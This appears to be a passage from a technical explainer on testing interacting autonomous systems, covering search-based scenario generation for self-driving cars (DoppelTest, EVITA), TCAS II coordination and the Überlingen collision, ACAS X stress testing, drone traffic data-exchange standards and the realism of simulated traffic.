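One of the programs that Kuhn and colleagues discuss was a planner that ran a NASA spacecraft without human intervention. Tests of every pair of inputs found more than 80% of the bugs that stopped the planner from producing a correct plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

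Kuhn and colleagues also caution that the method may work less well for real-time software and for failures that depend on a sequence of events. Cars at a junction involve both. The Mars Pathfinder probe failed when a complicated series of events left its critical processes waiting for one another. Time and distance are also continuous, so a tester must divide them into classes, such as "arrives less than a second later", and assume that everything within a class has the same effect, even though two cars might pass safely when one arrives 0.2 seconds after the other and collide when the gap is 0.6 seconds.

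In a covering array, a pair counts as covered after a single run. If two variants collide in 5% of their encounters at a junction, one run will miss the problem 95% of the time. Some failures also need more than two participants. In the test of adaptive cruise control with eight cars, the last car dropped below its minimum speed only because the six followers ahead of it had each enlarged the dip in speed. An array covering every pair of car models may not contain a line of cars like that. If a failure requires three particular variants in three particular positions, the 225 tests have only a one in 15 chance of including that combination.

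### Searching for a bad encounter

The tests in a covering array are fixed before the first one runs. A search uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, describes search as a common way to find critical driving scenarios. Many of these searches use a genetic algorithm, which works like selective breeding:

1. Write each scenario as a list of values, such as each car's starting point, destination and departure time, and create a first batch at random.
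2. Run every scenario in a simulator.
3. Score what happened, for example by how close the cars came to each other.
4. Keep the scenarios with the best scores. Make new ones by changing a value (mutation) or by combining parts of two scenarios (recombination).
5. Run the new batch, and repeat until the time runs out.

Suppose two cars pass a junction 14 metres apart. The search program then delays one car by half a second, and they pass 6 metres apart. A tester who recorded only collisions would count both runs as passes and miss that the second came closer to a collision. The program keeps the delay and tries further changes to it, so it can reach a collision in far fewer runs than random trials would need.

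The score also determines which failures the search can find. A search that rewards closeness is unlikely to favour two robots waiting at a safe distance on opposite sides of a doorway, even if they will wait there forever. Adaptive stress testing, a related method, searches for disturbances, such as sensor noise, that lead to an accident.

Testers often want several things from a scenario. Suppose they want many interactions but few cars, because a crowded scene is hard to analyse. Scenario P has 12 interactions among four cars, Q has 9 among two, and R has 8 among three. Q has more interactions and fewer cars than R, so the search can drop R. P has more interactions than Q but also more cars, so the search keeps both. NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm, ranks scenarios in this way, and when it must choose between equally ranked ones, it keeps those least like the rest.

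### A road full of copies

Huai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, used NSGA-II to test several self-driving cars together. They wanted to avoid a problem with earlier tools, which surrounded one self-driving car with simple obstacles. An obstacle moving at constant speed may hit the car from behind, which reveals no fault in the car's software.

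The tool DoppelTest has every car in a scene run the same driving software. Each copy should obey traffic rules and react to the others. Huai and colleagues, who built it, argue that if the cars still collide or break a rule, at least one of them must have driven badly, so the software they share must contain a fault.

They tested version 7.0 of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, on a simulated street in Sunnyvale, California, with one junction controlled by traffic lights and another by stop signs. A scenario contained at least two cars, sometimes pedestrians, and settings for the lights. Mutation could change a route or a departure time, or add and remove participants. The search had four goals:

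- bring road users as close together as possible;
- make the cars take many different kinds of decision, such as yielding or stopping for a light;
- give as many pairs as possible routes that cross;
- produce many violations.

DoppelTest's oracles checked for collisions, red-light violations, incomplete stops at stop signs, and failures to plan a route. DoppelTest gave each car the true positions of the others instead of its own sensor readings, so it could not find failures that arise when, for example, one car hides another from view.

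In 240 hours, the search found 165 scenarios with violations. Huai and colleagues checked each by hand and set aside 42 in which a simulated pedestrian had walked into a slow-moving car that had the right of way. They sorted the other 123 by fault:

| Fault in the driving software | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Reacts too late when another road user changes direction | 41 |
| Rolls slowly past a stop sign without stopping | 33 |
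| Fails to plan around a slow-moving obstacle | 19 |
| Predicts another road user's path wrongly | 12 |
| Borrows the opposing lane unsafely | 9 |
| Ignores a red light after stopping on the line | 5 |
| Overtakes at a junction when it should give way | 2 |
| Finds no route although one exists | 2 |

Of these violations, 83 are collisions. The other 40 are rolling stops, red lights and missing routes, which could happen on an empty road.

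One of the most complicated failures involved three cars. A yellow car moved into the opposing lane to pass a stationary green car, then saw a red car coming and stopped on the centre line to let it through. The red car's software treated the yellow car as an obstacle and moved out to go around it, but stopped because the green car was in the way. The yellow car then resumed its manoeuvre and returned to its own lane, where it hit the green car, which had started moving and reached 10 metres per second. The collision depended on the cars' positions and the order in which they acted. All three ran the same software, so a covering array of software variants would have treated the encounter as one combination.

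For comparison, Huai and colleagues ran random scenarios for another 240 hours, with one Apollo car among obstacles that moved at constant speed. These produced 1,109 collisions, and the team judged the obstacle solely responsible for every one. In 1,097, the obstacle hit the Apollo car from behind. This is good evidence that a raw count of collisions can mislead. But the random scenarios lacked both DoppelTest's search and its responsive partners, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

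### Must the shared software be at fault?

DoppelTest's documentation claims without qualification that at least one copy of the driving software will be responsible for any violation. The 42 pedestrian collisions are exceptions, because the pedestrians followed fixed routes and did not run the software.

Even when every participant runs the software under test, a violation reveals a fault in that software only if some way of driving would have avoided it. If a scenario starts with one car 5 metres behind another and closing at 20 metres per second, they will collide whatever the software does. DoppelTest largely avoids this by starting its cars from rest. The test equipment can also cause a violation. If the program that reports the other cars' positions sends them late, a car may hit another that its software could not have detected in time.

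The rules that define a violation can be unclear too. In the red-light cases, Apollo braked for a yellow light and came to rest on the stop line. It checked for signals only ahead of its front bumper, which was already past the line, so it ignored the light and completed its turn on red. The written law did not cover every detail of this situation, so whether it counted as a violation depended on the judgment of a police officer, who confirmed to Huai and colleagues that a driver would get a ticket.

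Cars can also fail as a group while each obeys the rules. Suppose four cars running the same software reach a junction together, and each must give way to the car on its right. Each car has another on its right, so all four wait. The fault lies in the traffic rule, although the software's designers could add a way to break the tie. DoppelTest's four oracles would not detect this deadlock, because none checks whether the cars reach their destinations.

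The inference is still useful for sorting results. It removes a large class of collisions that a developer could do nothing about and leaves few enough to check by hand. That check is essential, since it rejected a quarter of the scenarios. Finding no violations is weaker evidence, because copies of the same system share the same conventions, so testing them together cannot reveal conflicts between different conventions.

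### Rewarding interaction instead of collisions

Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* that searches that reward violations tend to keep finding the same few problems. Their tool, EVITA, instead rewards interactions between cars and uses collisions only to judge the results.

EVITA defines an interaction so that a program can check for it at every step of a simulation. An interaction occurs when a car changes its planned path and something nearby, such as another car or a traffic light, probably caused the change.

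Apollo's planner sends a message when it makes a new plan, including the reason, so EVITA can read both from the message. FrenetiX, the other driving system in the study, makes a new plan in every control cycle even if nothing has changed. For FrenetiX, EVITA compares each plan with the previous one over the period that both cover:

D = |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₕ − qₕ|.

Here pₖ is where the old plan puts the car at a given future moment, and qₖ is where the new plan puts it. For example, if the new plan moves the car sideways by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres at three future moments, D is 3 metres. If D exceeds a threshold, the car has replanned, and EVITA then checks whether another vehicle was close enough to explain the change.

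This takes much less computation than the influence score for robots in doorways, which requires removing a robot and running the planning again. But it is weaker evidence of cause, because a car may change its plan for an unrelated reason while another car is nearby. Cavaleri and colleagues inspected a sample and found that such false positives had little effect.

Failures to react may matter more than the interactions EVITA counts. A car that should react to another but does not keeps its old plan, so EVITA counts no interaction. In DoppelTest's results, late reactions to a change of direction were the most common fault.

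EVITA also uses NSGA-II, with three fitness functions, the scores that the search tries to improve:

- the total number of interactions, which it maximizes;
- the difference between the scenario's interactions and those of earlier scenarios, which it also maximizes;
- the number of cars, which it minimizes.

To measure how different a new scenario is from earlier ones, EVITA sorts its interactions by how the planned path changed, for example to the left or backwards, and counts each type. It then takes the straight-line distance between this list of counts and the most similar earlier list. As a result, a scenario with more interactions of a familiar type can score as more different than one with a new type. If an earlier scenario had 40 changes to the left and none to the right, one with 80 to the left and none to the right is 40 units away, but one with 35 to the left and 5 to the right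 is only about 7 units away.

Cavaleri and colleagues ran EVITA and DoppelTest on both driving systems. FrenetiX drove on five simulated road networks, taken from suburban roads in Asia and Europe and an American highway, with two to eight cars and three hours of searching on each. Apollo drove on the street in Sunnyvale with two to five cars. They repeated each experiment ten times, because a search that starts from random scenarios can succeed by chance.

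With FrenetiX, EVITA triggered more interactions than DoppelTest and found more kinds of collision on all five networks. With Apollo, the results were:

| | EVITA | DoppelTest |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions | Similar number | Similar number, slightly more varied |
| Collisions | 53 | 30 |
| Unique collisions | 14 | 4 |

Cavaleri and colleagues report the collisions as single figures, without the spread between repetitions. They also give the budget for the Apollo experiments as 24 hours in their list of settings and 12 hours of processor time in their results. Twelve hours fits the output better, since 470 to 570 scenarios at 76 to 92 seconds each take about that long.

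They conclude that more diverse interactions lead to more diverse collisions. The FrenetiX results are consistent with this, but the Apollo results are not. On Apollo, DoppelTest produced slightly more varied interactions than EVITA but found far fewer kinds of collision, so something else must have helped EVITA. It may have helped that EVITA's cars can start at speed, while DoppelTest's start from rest, but Cavaleri and colleagues say the results held when they repeated EVITA's experiments with cars that started from rest.

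"Unique" here refers to the type of collision, which EVITA classifies by the part of the car hit, the relative speed and the angle, giving 968 possible types. One fault that causes crashes at 19 and 21 km/h can therefore count as two types, while two different faults that cause similar crashes count as one. The 14 types are not comparable with DoppelTest's eight categories of fault, which people identified by examining each case.

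Both studies used copies of one driving system in each scenario and never tested Apollo with FrenetiX, so neither addresses interactions among the 15 variants from five makers. A tester could combine the two approaches by using a covering array to choose the variants and a search to set the conditions in which they meet. Searching each of the array's 225 line-ups for 12 hours would take 2,700 hours, or less than six days on 20 computers. Searching all 50,625 possible line-ups would take the same computers more than three years.

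### When to stop searching

DoppelTest and EVITA stop when their time runs out, regardless of what they have missed. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) describes coverage as one way to decide when to stop. With a covering array, the tester stops when every pair has occurred. A search could similarly stop when it has produced every type of interaction on a list.

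EVITA records interactions on a grid by how far, and in which direction, each one changed a car's planned path. It filled the whole grid on some of the FrenetiX networks. Once the grid is full, EVITA cannot record further progress, even if the next scenario would cause a new kind of crash. A finer grid takes longer to fill, so the stopping point depends partly on the resolution the tester chooses.

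Coverage can also fall as tests become more useful, so choosing tests by coverage alone can favour the less useful ones. Franco-Vivo simulated up to five pedestrians around one self-driving car on a straight road, with several kinds of pedestrian behaviour. He was looking for pedestrians who stepped into the car's path while it could still avoid them, and he ended each test when that happened. When there were few pedestrians, those with more capable decision-making covered a smaller share of the possible situations because they stepped into the car's path sooner, which ended the tests earlier.

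*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes using the proportion of untested combinations to help estimate the remaining risk. Listing the untested combinations is helpful, but their proportion can be far from their share of real encounters. Suppose one of the 15 variants makes up 40% of cars and a tester has covered every pair except that variant with itself. Coverage is 119 out of 120 pairs, or 99%, but if cars meet at random, 16% of encounters are between two cars of that variant.

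If the tests are random samples of real encounters, testers can use the results to estimate how much they have missed. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next test shows a new type of interaction is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. With 500 tests and ten types seen once, the chance is about 2%. The formula does not apply to tests chosen by searching for scenarios unlike the earlier ones, because those tests are not random samples.

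### From a failure to a failure rate

The share of failures in a search is not the failure rate on the road, because the search keeps changing the scenarios to make violations more likely. DoppelTest took about 47 seconds per scenario, so 240 hours would allow roughly 18,000 scenarios. Its 123 violations are about 0.7% of that number, but this does not mean that Apollo fails in 0.7% of encounters. A better search would find more violations in the same software.

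To estimate a failure rate directly, testers have to sample each kind of encounter as often as it occurs in use. If n random encounters produce no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To claim with that confidence that fewer than one encounter in a million fails, they need about three million runs without a failure. At 47 seconds each, those runs would occupy one set of computers for about four and a half years.

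A failure found by search can reduce this work by showing where to sample. Suppose a search finds collisions when two cars reach a junction less than half a second apart just as the light turns yellow. The tester can then run random encounters within that group of situations. If traffic records show that one encounter in 2,000 belongs to the group, and 12% of the random runs within it end in a collision, the group contributes

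(1/2,000) × 0.12 = 0.00006,

or about one collision in 17,000 encounters. Some 450 runs within the group, or six hours of simulation, would estimate the 12% to within about three percentage points. Random sampling from all traffic would need about 900,000 runs to include as many such encounters.

The result is a minimum for the overall collision rate, because other groups of situations may also produce collisions. Its accuracy depends on the one-in-2,000 figure, which the new cars may change.

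## How is a rule for coordinating systems validated?

When a search finds two systems that clash, their makers can sometimes fix the problem with a shared rule, such as "the lower serial number goes first" for robots at a doorway. The rule then needs testing too, because it may give a bad result in some encounter even if every system implements it exactly. The group can also fail if somebody does not follow the rule.

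Aviation provides two cases. Airliners avoid each other in an emergency by following a single rule that engineers designed for all of them. Drone operators plan their flights with software that competing companies build to a common standard.

### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) is equipment on airliners that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, in an emergency, issues an instruction to climb or descend. The pilots fly the manoeuvre, so the rule depends on people as well as machines.

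The FAA, the American aviation regulator, traces this work to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in its booklet on the system. Some prototypes of the late 1960s and early 1970s worked properly in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines rejected them because they would have raised too many unnecessary alarms in the crowded airspace around airports. Staged encounters always contain a conflict, so they cannot show how often the equipment raises an alarm when there is none.

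TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio. From the replies it works out each aircraft's distance, bearing and, usually, altitude. It then estimates the time left until the closest approach:

τ = distance / closing speed.

Two aircraft 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at 0.2 nautical miles per second have about 35 seconds left. TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the time left and the altitude difference both fall below set limits, it issues a resolution advisory, the instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. To choose one, the unit:

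1. projects the other aircraft's path to the closest approach;
2. projects its own path for a climb and for a descent, assuming that the pilot begins to respond within five seconds and reaches 1,500 feet per minute;
3. picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, unless that means crossing the other aircraft's altitude and the opposite direction would give enough;
4. picks the mildest manoeuvre in that direction that still gives enough separation.

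If both aircraft carry TCAS II, each unit checks for a message from the other before choosing whether to climb or descend. A unit that has chosen to climb sends a message every second that restricts the other to descending. Usually one unit detects the threat slightly earlier, and the second takes the opposite direction. If both detect it at the same moment, they may choose the same direction. In that case, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its choice, and every transponder's address is unique. This is the same as the serial-number rule for doorway robots, except that every manufacturer has to use the same version.

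### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people aboard died. Both aircraft carried TCAS II version 7.0, and both were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses. The official account is the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators. They reconstructed the last minute from recordings:

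| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | | Controller begins an instruction to descend |
| 21:34:56 | Advisory to descend | Advisory to climb |
| 21:34:57 | Starts to descend | Starts to descend |
| 21:35:03 | | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:10 | Advisory to descend faster | |
| 21:35:19 | Crew report their TCAS descent | |
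| 21:35:24 | | Advisory to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

One controller in Zurich was handling the whole airspace while his colleague rested. Technicians had taken the visual conflict warning and the direct telephone lines out of service for planned work. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone him. He was busy with a delayed Airbus at the next workstation, noticed the conflict late, and did not hear the Boeing crew report their descent. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, but the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.

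The two TCAS units had worked as designed. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. A rough calculation supports this. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after those advisories. If each crew had waited five seconds and then reached 1,500 feet per minute, each aircraft would have moved about 740 feet by then. With one climbing and the other descending, they would have ended up nearly 1,500 feet apart.

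The crews lacked a clear shared rule for what to do when a controller and TCAS disagreed. One passage in the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvring against an advisory, but another described keeping a visual lookout and following controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller had priority. The BFU also judged the international regulations incomplete and partly contradictory. It concluded that the only procedure that suited the design was to follow the advisory immediately and report it to the controller.

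There is a case for giving pilots more freedom, because TCAS relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports, and the FAA acknowledges that the system will cause some near-collisions. Ignoring an advisory is much less dangerous than doing the opposite, which can cancel the effect of the other aircraft's manoeuvre. A crew that stays level still benefits from that manoeuvre. German guidance from 2000 already let pilots disregard an advisory if they could see the other aircraft and knew that no change of path was necessary, but told them never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction, because TCAS might be coordinating with another aircraft without their knowledge.

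### Why the advisories did not reverse

Version 7.0 could reverse both aircraft's advisories if an encounter developed unexpectedly, but only under certain conditions. The predicted separation had to be greater in the new direction than in the old one, and more than 100 feet. The aircraft also had to be already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first advisory, and at least four had to remain. The designers wanted to avoid frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less.

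The BFU found that the encounter at Überlingen did not meet these conditions. The aircraft descended at almost the same rate, and eight seconds before the collision they were still less than 100 feet apart in altitude. Both units therefore kept strengthening their original advisories. When the Boeing's crew obeyed the instruction to descend faster, the altitude difference shrank.

Engineers had developed a change to the reversal logic, called CP 112, before the accident. When EUROCONTROL simulated the encounter again with this change, the advisories reversed. The Boeing's crew would have received an instruction to climb while the Tupolev continued its descent, and the aircraft would have separated sufficiently if the Boeing's crew had complied.

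Logic that reverses its advisories more readily might cause collisions in other encounters, so one successful rerun was not enough to justify changing every unit. According to the FAA, European and American teams validated the changes extensively before the standard for version 7.1 appeared in June 2008. The new logic recognises a "vertical chase", in which two aircraft at similar altitudes climb or descend together because one is not following its advisory. It also handles a chase with an aircraft that has no TCAS.

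Version 7.1 also replaced the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". Monitoring of European flights, described in *TCAS II version 7.1*, had found many cases in which pilots heard the old phrase and increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it.

Simulated pilots who always respond correctly would not have exposed either problem. Analysts had earlier calculated from radar data that 90% of conflicts would require a vertical movement of less than 300 feet, but an evaluation of version 6.04a found that aircraft in service often moved much further, which disrupted controllers' work. The designers of version 7.0 tried to reduce these movements. According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, even version 7.1 left some conflicts between TCAS and air traffic control procedures unresolved.

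### Comparing risk with and without the rule

To judge whether a change helps overall, engineers calculate a risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it).

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the collision avoidance system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 1 means that the system makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means that it increases the risk.

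Near-collisions are too rare for engineers to measure the ratio by waiting for them. They use an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft fly when they come close, typically estimated from radar recordings. The model assigns probabilities to altitudes, speeds, turns and climb rates, and to how these change during the encounter. A simulator draws many encounters from the model and runs each one twice, with and without the system. Comparing the two runs separates the near-collisions the system failed to prevent from those it caused.

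Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 simulated encounters end in a near-collision when neither aircraft has TCAS. The results with TCAS might be as follows (all the figures are invented):

| Aircraft and crews | Not prevented | Caused by TCAS | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One equipped, and its crew complies | 320 | 40 | 0.18 |
| Both equipped, and both crews comply | 60 | 20 | 0.04 |
| Both equipped, but one crew does the opposite | 700 | 500 | 0.60 |

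Equipping a second aircraft with TCAS does not guarantee less risk. A TCAS unit facing an unequipped aircraft responds only to that aircraft's movements. When the other aircraft also has TCAS, the unit relies on the direction in the other unit's message as well, and that direction is wrong if the other crew flies the opposite way. Before version 7.0, TCAS could reverse an advisory against an unequipped aircraft but not against an equipped one.

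If one crew does the opposite in 5% of encounters between equipped aircraft, the overall risk ratio is

0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.068.

Those few encounters contribute 0.030, or 44% of the remaining risk. If better reversal logic cut their ratio from 0.60 to 0.20, the overall figure would fall to 0.048. Halving the risk in all the other encounters would lower it about as much. But engineers who assumed that every crew complies would calculate 0.04 with either version of the logic and see no benefit.

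The FAA reports that TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number that would occur without it, a risk ratio below 0.1. This is strong evidence that the system is worth having. But the ratio depends on the mix of encounters and pilot responses in the safety studies, and because it is an average, it can be low even if the logic does badly in a rare type of encounter.

### Computing the rule instead of writing it

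Engineers wrote the TCAS logic by hand as a set of rules. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) explains that the rules had become too complex to adapt easily. In the successor, ACAS X, engineers specify what the logic should achieve, and a program computes tables containing a score for each possible advisory in each situation. In flight, the unit looks up the current situation in the tables.

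The program uses dynamic programming, which starts at the closest approach and works backwards. In its general form, the lowest expected cost J from situation s is

J(s) = minₐ [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)].

Here a is an advisory, or no advisory, c is its immediate cost, and P is the probability that situation s′ follows. The sum covers every possible next situation.

As a made-up example, suppose a near-collision has a penalty of 10,000 and an alert has a penalty of 10. Alerting now leaves a 0.1% chance of a near-collision, so the expected penalty is 10 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 20. The unit could instead wait five seconds to see whether the other aircraft levels off by itself. If it does not, a late alert leaves a 1% chance of a near-collision, for an expected penalty of 10 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 110. If the other aircraft levels off 90% of the time, waiting has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 110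 = 11 and is the better choice. The overall chance of a near-collision is still 0.1%, but the pilots hear a tenth as many alerts. If the other aircraft levels off only 70% of the time, waiting has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 110 = 33, and the unit should alert immediately.

To validate this logic, engineers have to examine its penalties and probabilities, because the tables are optimal only for the pilots and aircraft in the model. If real pilots respond more slowly than modeled, waiting is riskier than calculated, even though the program has solved the equation correctly. The tables are also part of the standard, so manufacturers can use the same numbers instead of each interpreting a written description of the logic.

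### Searching for the likeliest failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee et al., 2018) describes tests of ACAS X prototypes. Near mid-air collisions cannot be eliminated, because sensors are noisy, pilots take time to respond, and a system that alerted at the slightest doubt would be unusable. Finding one failure is therefore not very informative, and the developers needed to know which failures were most likely.

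The simulator contained models of the sensors, aircraft and pilots, all partly random. Its random numbers came from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* describes how the search chose the seeds and the simulator used them to generate the details of each encounter. An engineer could replay any failure exactly by reusing its seeds.

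The search used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which choices to make. A run that did not end in a near-collision received an infinite penalty. Otherwise, the reward was the logarithm of the run's probability:

log P = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₜ,

where each p is the probability of what happened at one time step. Suppose one near-collision requires an unusually slow pilot, with probability 0.01, and a large altitude error, with probability 0.05. The product is 0.0005. Another requires four ordinary events, each with probability 0.2, and their product is 0.0016. The second near-collision is about three times as likely, although more things have to happen, so it earns the higher reward.

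The searches for failures between self-driving cars rewarded violations or interactions, however improbable the circumstances. Adaptive stress testing rewards probable failures, so developers have a better reason to act on what it finds. They might change a penalty or recompute the tables with a more realistic model of pilots. They would then have to recalculate the risk ratio, because the change affects every other encounter. The same kind of search can also compare two versions of the logic by rewarding encounters that the old version resolves and the new one does not.

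The method still relies on the simulator's probabilities. If a simulator almost never has a pilot descend after an advisory to climb, an encounter like Überlingen will rank far below failures caused by sensor noise. The most likely single failure may also account for a small part of the total risk, so the search cannot replace the risk ratio. In September 2018, RTCA, an American body that sets standards for aircraft electronics, accepted ACAS X as the next standard for airborne collision avoidance.

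### Sharing flight plans between rival drone companies

TCAS acts in the last minute before a possible collision. Drone traffic management is meant to prevent conflicts earlier, while operators are still planning their flights. An operator uses a service supplier, which is a company or in-house team whose software exchanges plans with the other suppliers. The suppliers build their software separately, and ASTM's standard F3548 (2021) specifies what they must exchange.

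Planning a flight takes several steps:

1. The supplier describes the flight as a series of volumes, each a block of airspace with a start and end time.
2. It asks a shared directory which other suppliers have plans nearby at that time.
3. It requests the details from those suppliers and checks for overlaps.
4. If there is no conflict, it registers the flight in the directory. Otherwise, the operator has to change the route or time.

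For example, suppose one drone operator reserves the air above a car park from 10:00 to 10:05, and another wants the same block from 10:03 to 10:08. The reservations overlap for two minutes, so the second operator might delay its flight until 10:05.

Two suppliers could also check the block at the same moment, both find it free, and both register a flight. The directory prevents this by requiring each supplier to prove that it knows the latest version of every nearby plan. Once one supplier registers its flight, the other's information is out of date, so the directory refuses the second request and that supplier must check again. The directory therefore accepts whichever plan reaches it first, whereas TCAS breaks ties by comparing addresses.

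The standard also covers what happens after take-off. The roles ASTM lists include monitoring whether flights conform to their plans and managing constraints on the use of airspace. A drone that leaves its reserved volume may enter another flight's, so a plan without conflicts is useful only if the drones mostly keep to it.

### Testing the suppliers together

InterUSS, an open-source project of the Linux Foundation, provides automated tests for this standard. A test program takes the place of the operators and sends flight requests to the suppliers' real software. It might ask supplier A to plan a flight and then supplier B to plan an overlapping one. B should refuse, and A's plan should remain unchanged. The program can then swap the roles. Companies need not reveal their code, because the tests depend only on how their software responds. Other tests try to change a plan with the wrong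 credentials, because the rule would not work if one supplier could delete another's plan.

A sample report from InterUSS marks checks as "Pass" or "Not tested". A report with no failures may therefore still include a requirement that the test never checked, for instance because the situation that would trigger it did not occur.

The FAA tried the standard with six suppliers between July 2022 and April 2023. The trial included airspace restrictions and priority flights. The FAA's *UFT Final Report* concluded that the automated tests were effective at checking suppliers' functions, and that information about other flights helped operators plan or replan their own.

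Commercial operators around Dallas–Fort Worth then began using the InterUSS tests to qualify for about 10,000 square kilometres of shared airspace. According to CANSO's *2024 uncrewed operations have arrived*, several had completed this phase and others were still working on it. The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* requires suppliers that offer conflict detection and conformance monitoring to provide a report from an accepted test program.

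This is good evidence that rival companies can build separate systems that exchange plans correctly. It does not include near-collision rates with and without the service, so nobody can calculate a risk ratio from it. Two drones might have stayed apart because the suppliers detected a conflict, or because there were few flights and their routes rarely crossed.

### American drone rules at the end of 2026

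The FAA has proposed general rules to replace case-by-case approvals for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. The main proposal, Part 108, would require a permit for smaller, lower-risk operations and a certificate for more complex ones. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that a companion proposal, Part 146, would require certification for companies that check for conflicts and monitor flights. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes these data services as a possible new layer of digital infrastructure for aviation.

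According to NBAA (2025), an American business aviation association, operators could provide the services themselves instead of buying them from another company, if they obtained the same approval. The number of separately built systems might therefore grow almost as fast as the number of operators, which would make common tests more important.

Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that the FAA had submitted the final version of Part 108 to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026, without making its contents public. It was still under review on 3 December, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. According to InterUSS, European authorities can use the same open-source tests to check that suppliers meet the data-exchange requirements of the EU's drone traffic rules.

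### One design or many makers

Pairs of TCAS II units are easier to test because their logic is designed centrally and is the same in every unit of a given version. With three versions in service, engineers have only six pairings of versions to simulate. However, a fault in the logic affects every aircraft that uses it, and replacing it takes years. Engineers had CP 112 before July 2002, but the FAA did not expect units with version 7.1 to enter service until 2010 or 2011.

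Drone suppliers can correct their software much faster, and a fault in one company's planner may not exist in another's. However, they share only the standard and its tests. If the standard is ambiguous, two suppliers may interpret it differently. Suppose one treats a volume that ends at 10:05 as free at exactly 10:05, while another keeps it reserved until the following second. If no test includes back-to-back flights, both suppliers pass, and their systems disagree the first time a customer books such a flight. A tester can reduce this risk by testing the suppliers' software with each other's as well as with the test program. Six suppliers form 15 pairs, which is manageable for automated tests.

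Conformance tests also don't show whether the rule itself keeps drones apart. In assume-guarantee terms, they check a sample of cases to see whether each supplier keeps its guarantees, but not whether those guarantees are enough to prevent collisions. A supplier could reserve a corridor 20 metres wide for a drone that drifts 30 metres in a strong wind. Every message would be correct, but the drone could still leave its corridor and hit another. ASTM limits the standard's safety case to planning flights without conflicts, and states that this is not a full safety case for any particular operator.

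The rule also covers only the flights that use it. If 90% of flights share their plans and encounters are random, both aircraft share their plans in 81% of encounters (0.9 × 0.9). In the other 19%, the drones need another way to detect and avoid each other.

Even with full participation, a first-come rule can work badly. One operator might reserve large blocks of airspace for an hour to make ten-minute flights, forcing its competitors to take long detours. All suppliers would still pass the tests for conflicts, just as the waiting robots at the doorway pass a test for collisions. To detect this problem, a tester would have to simulate a full day's demand from all operators and measure delays and refused flights as well as overlaps.

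## When does a simulated interaction count as evidence about a real one?

The searches for failing encounters and most of the tests with unfamiliar partners took place in simulators, and the risk ratios for aircraft also came from simulations. A simulator can run thousands of near-collisions without hurting anybody, but the results depend on how the simulated partners respond to the system under test. If a simulated driver doesn't brake when a real one would have, the collision that follows comes from an error in the simulator. Much of the research on this problem concerns self-driving cars, where researchers can compare simulated traffic with large recordings of real traffic.

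### Traffic that cannot react

The easiest way to fill a simulated road with traffic is to replay a recording. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) presents nuPlan, a widely used collection of recorded driving with its own simulator. The tester lets a planner, the software that chooses a car's path, control one of the recorded cars, and the simulator can move every other road user exactly as recorded.

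The replay stops being realistic once the planner does something the recorded driver did not. Suppose both the planner's car and a recorded car 20 metres behind it are travelling at 15 metres per second. The planner slows to 10 because a pedestrian is standing near the kerb. The recorded car keeps its speed and hits the planner's car four seconds later, although a real driver would probably have slowed. *CaRL* (2025), which introduces a planner trained by trial and error, notes that even staying still can lead to collisions in replayed traffic.

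Replay can also make an aggressive planner look better than it is. If the planner moves its car into a small gap between two others, a real driver behind might speed up to close the gap, or brake so hard that the next car has to brake as well. A recorded car doesn't react, so the test doesn't penalise the manoeuvre as long as the planner's car fits. An oracle could ignore all collisions in which the planner's car is hit from behind, but it would then also ignore those the planner caused by cutting in too closely.

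### Rule-based and learned drivers

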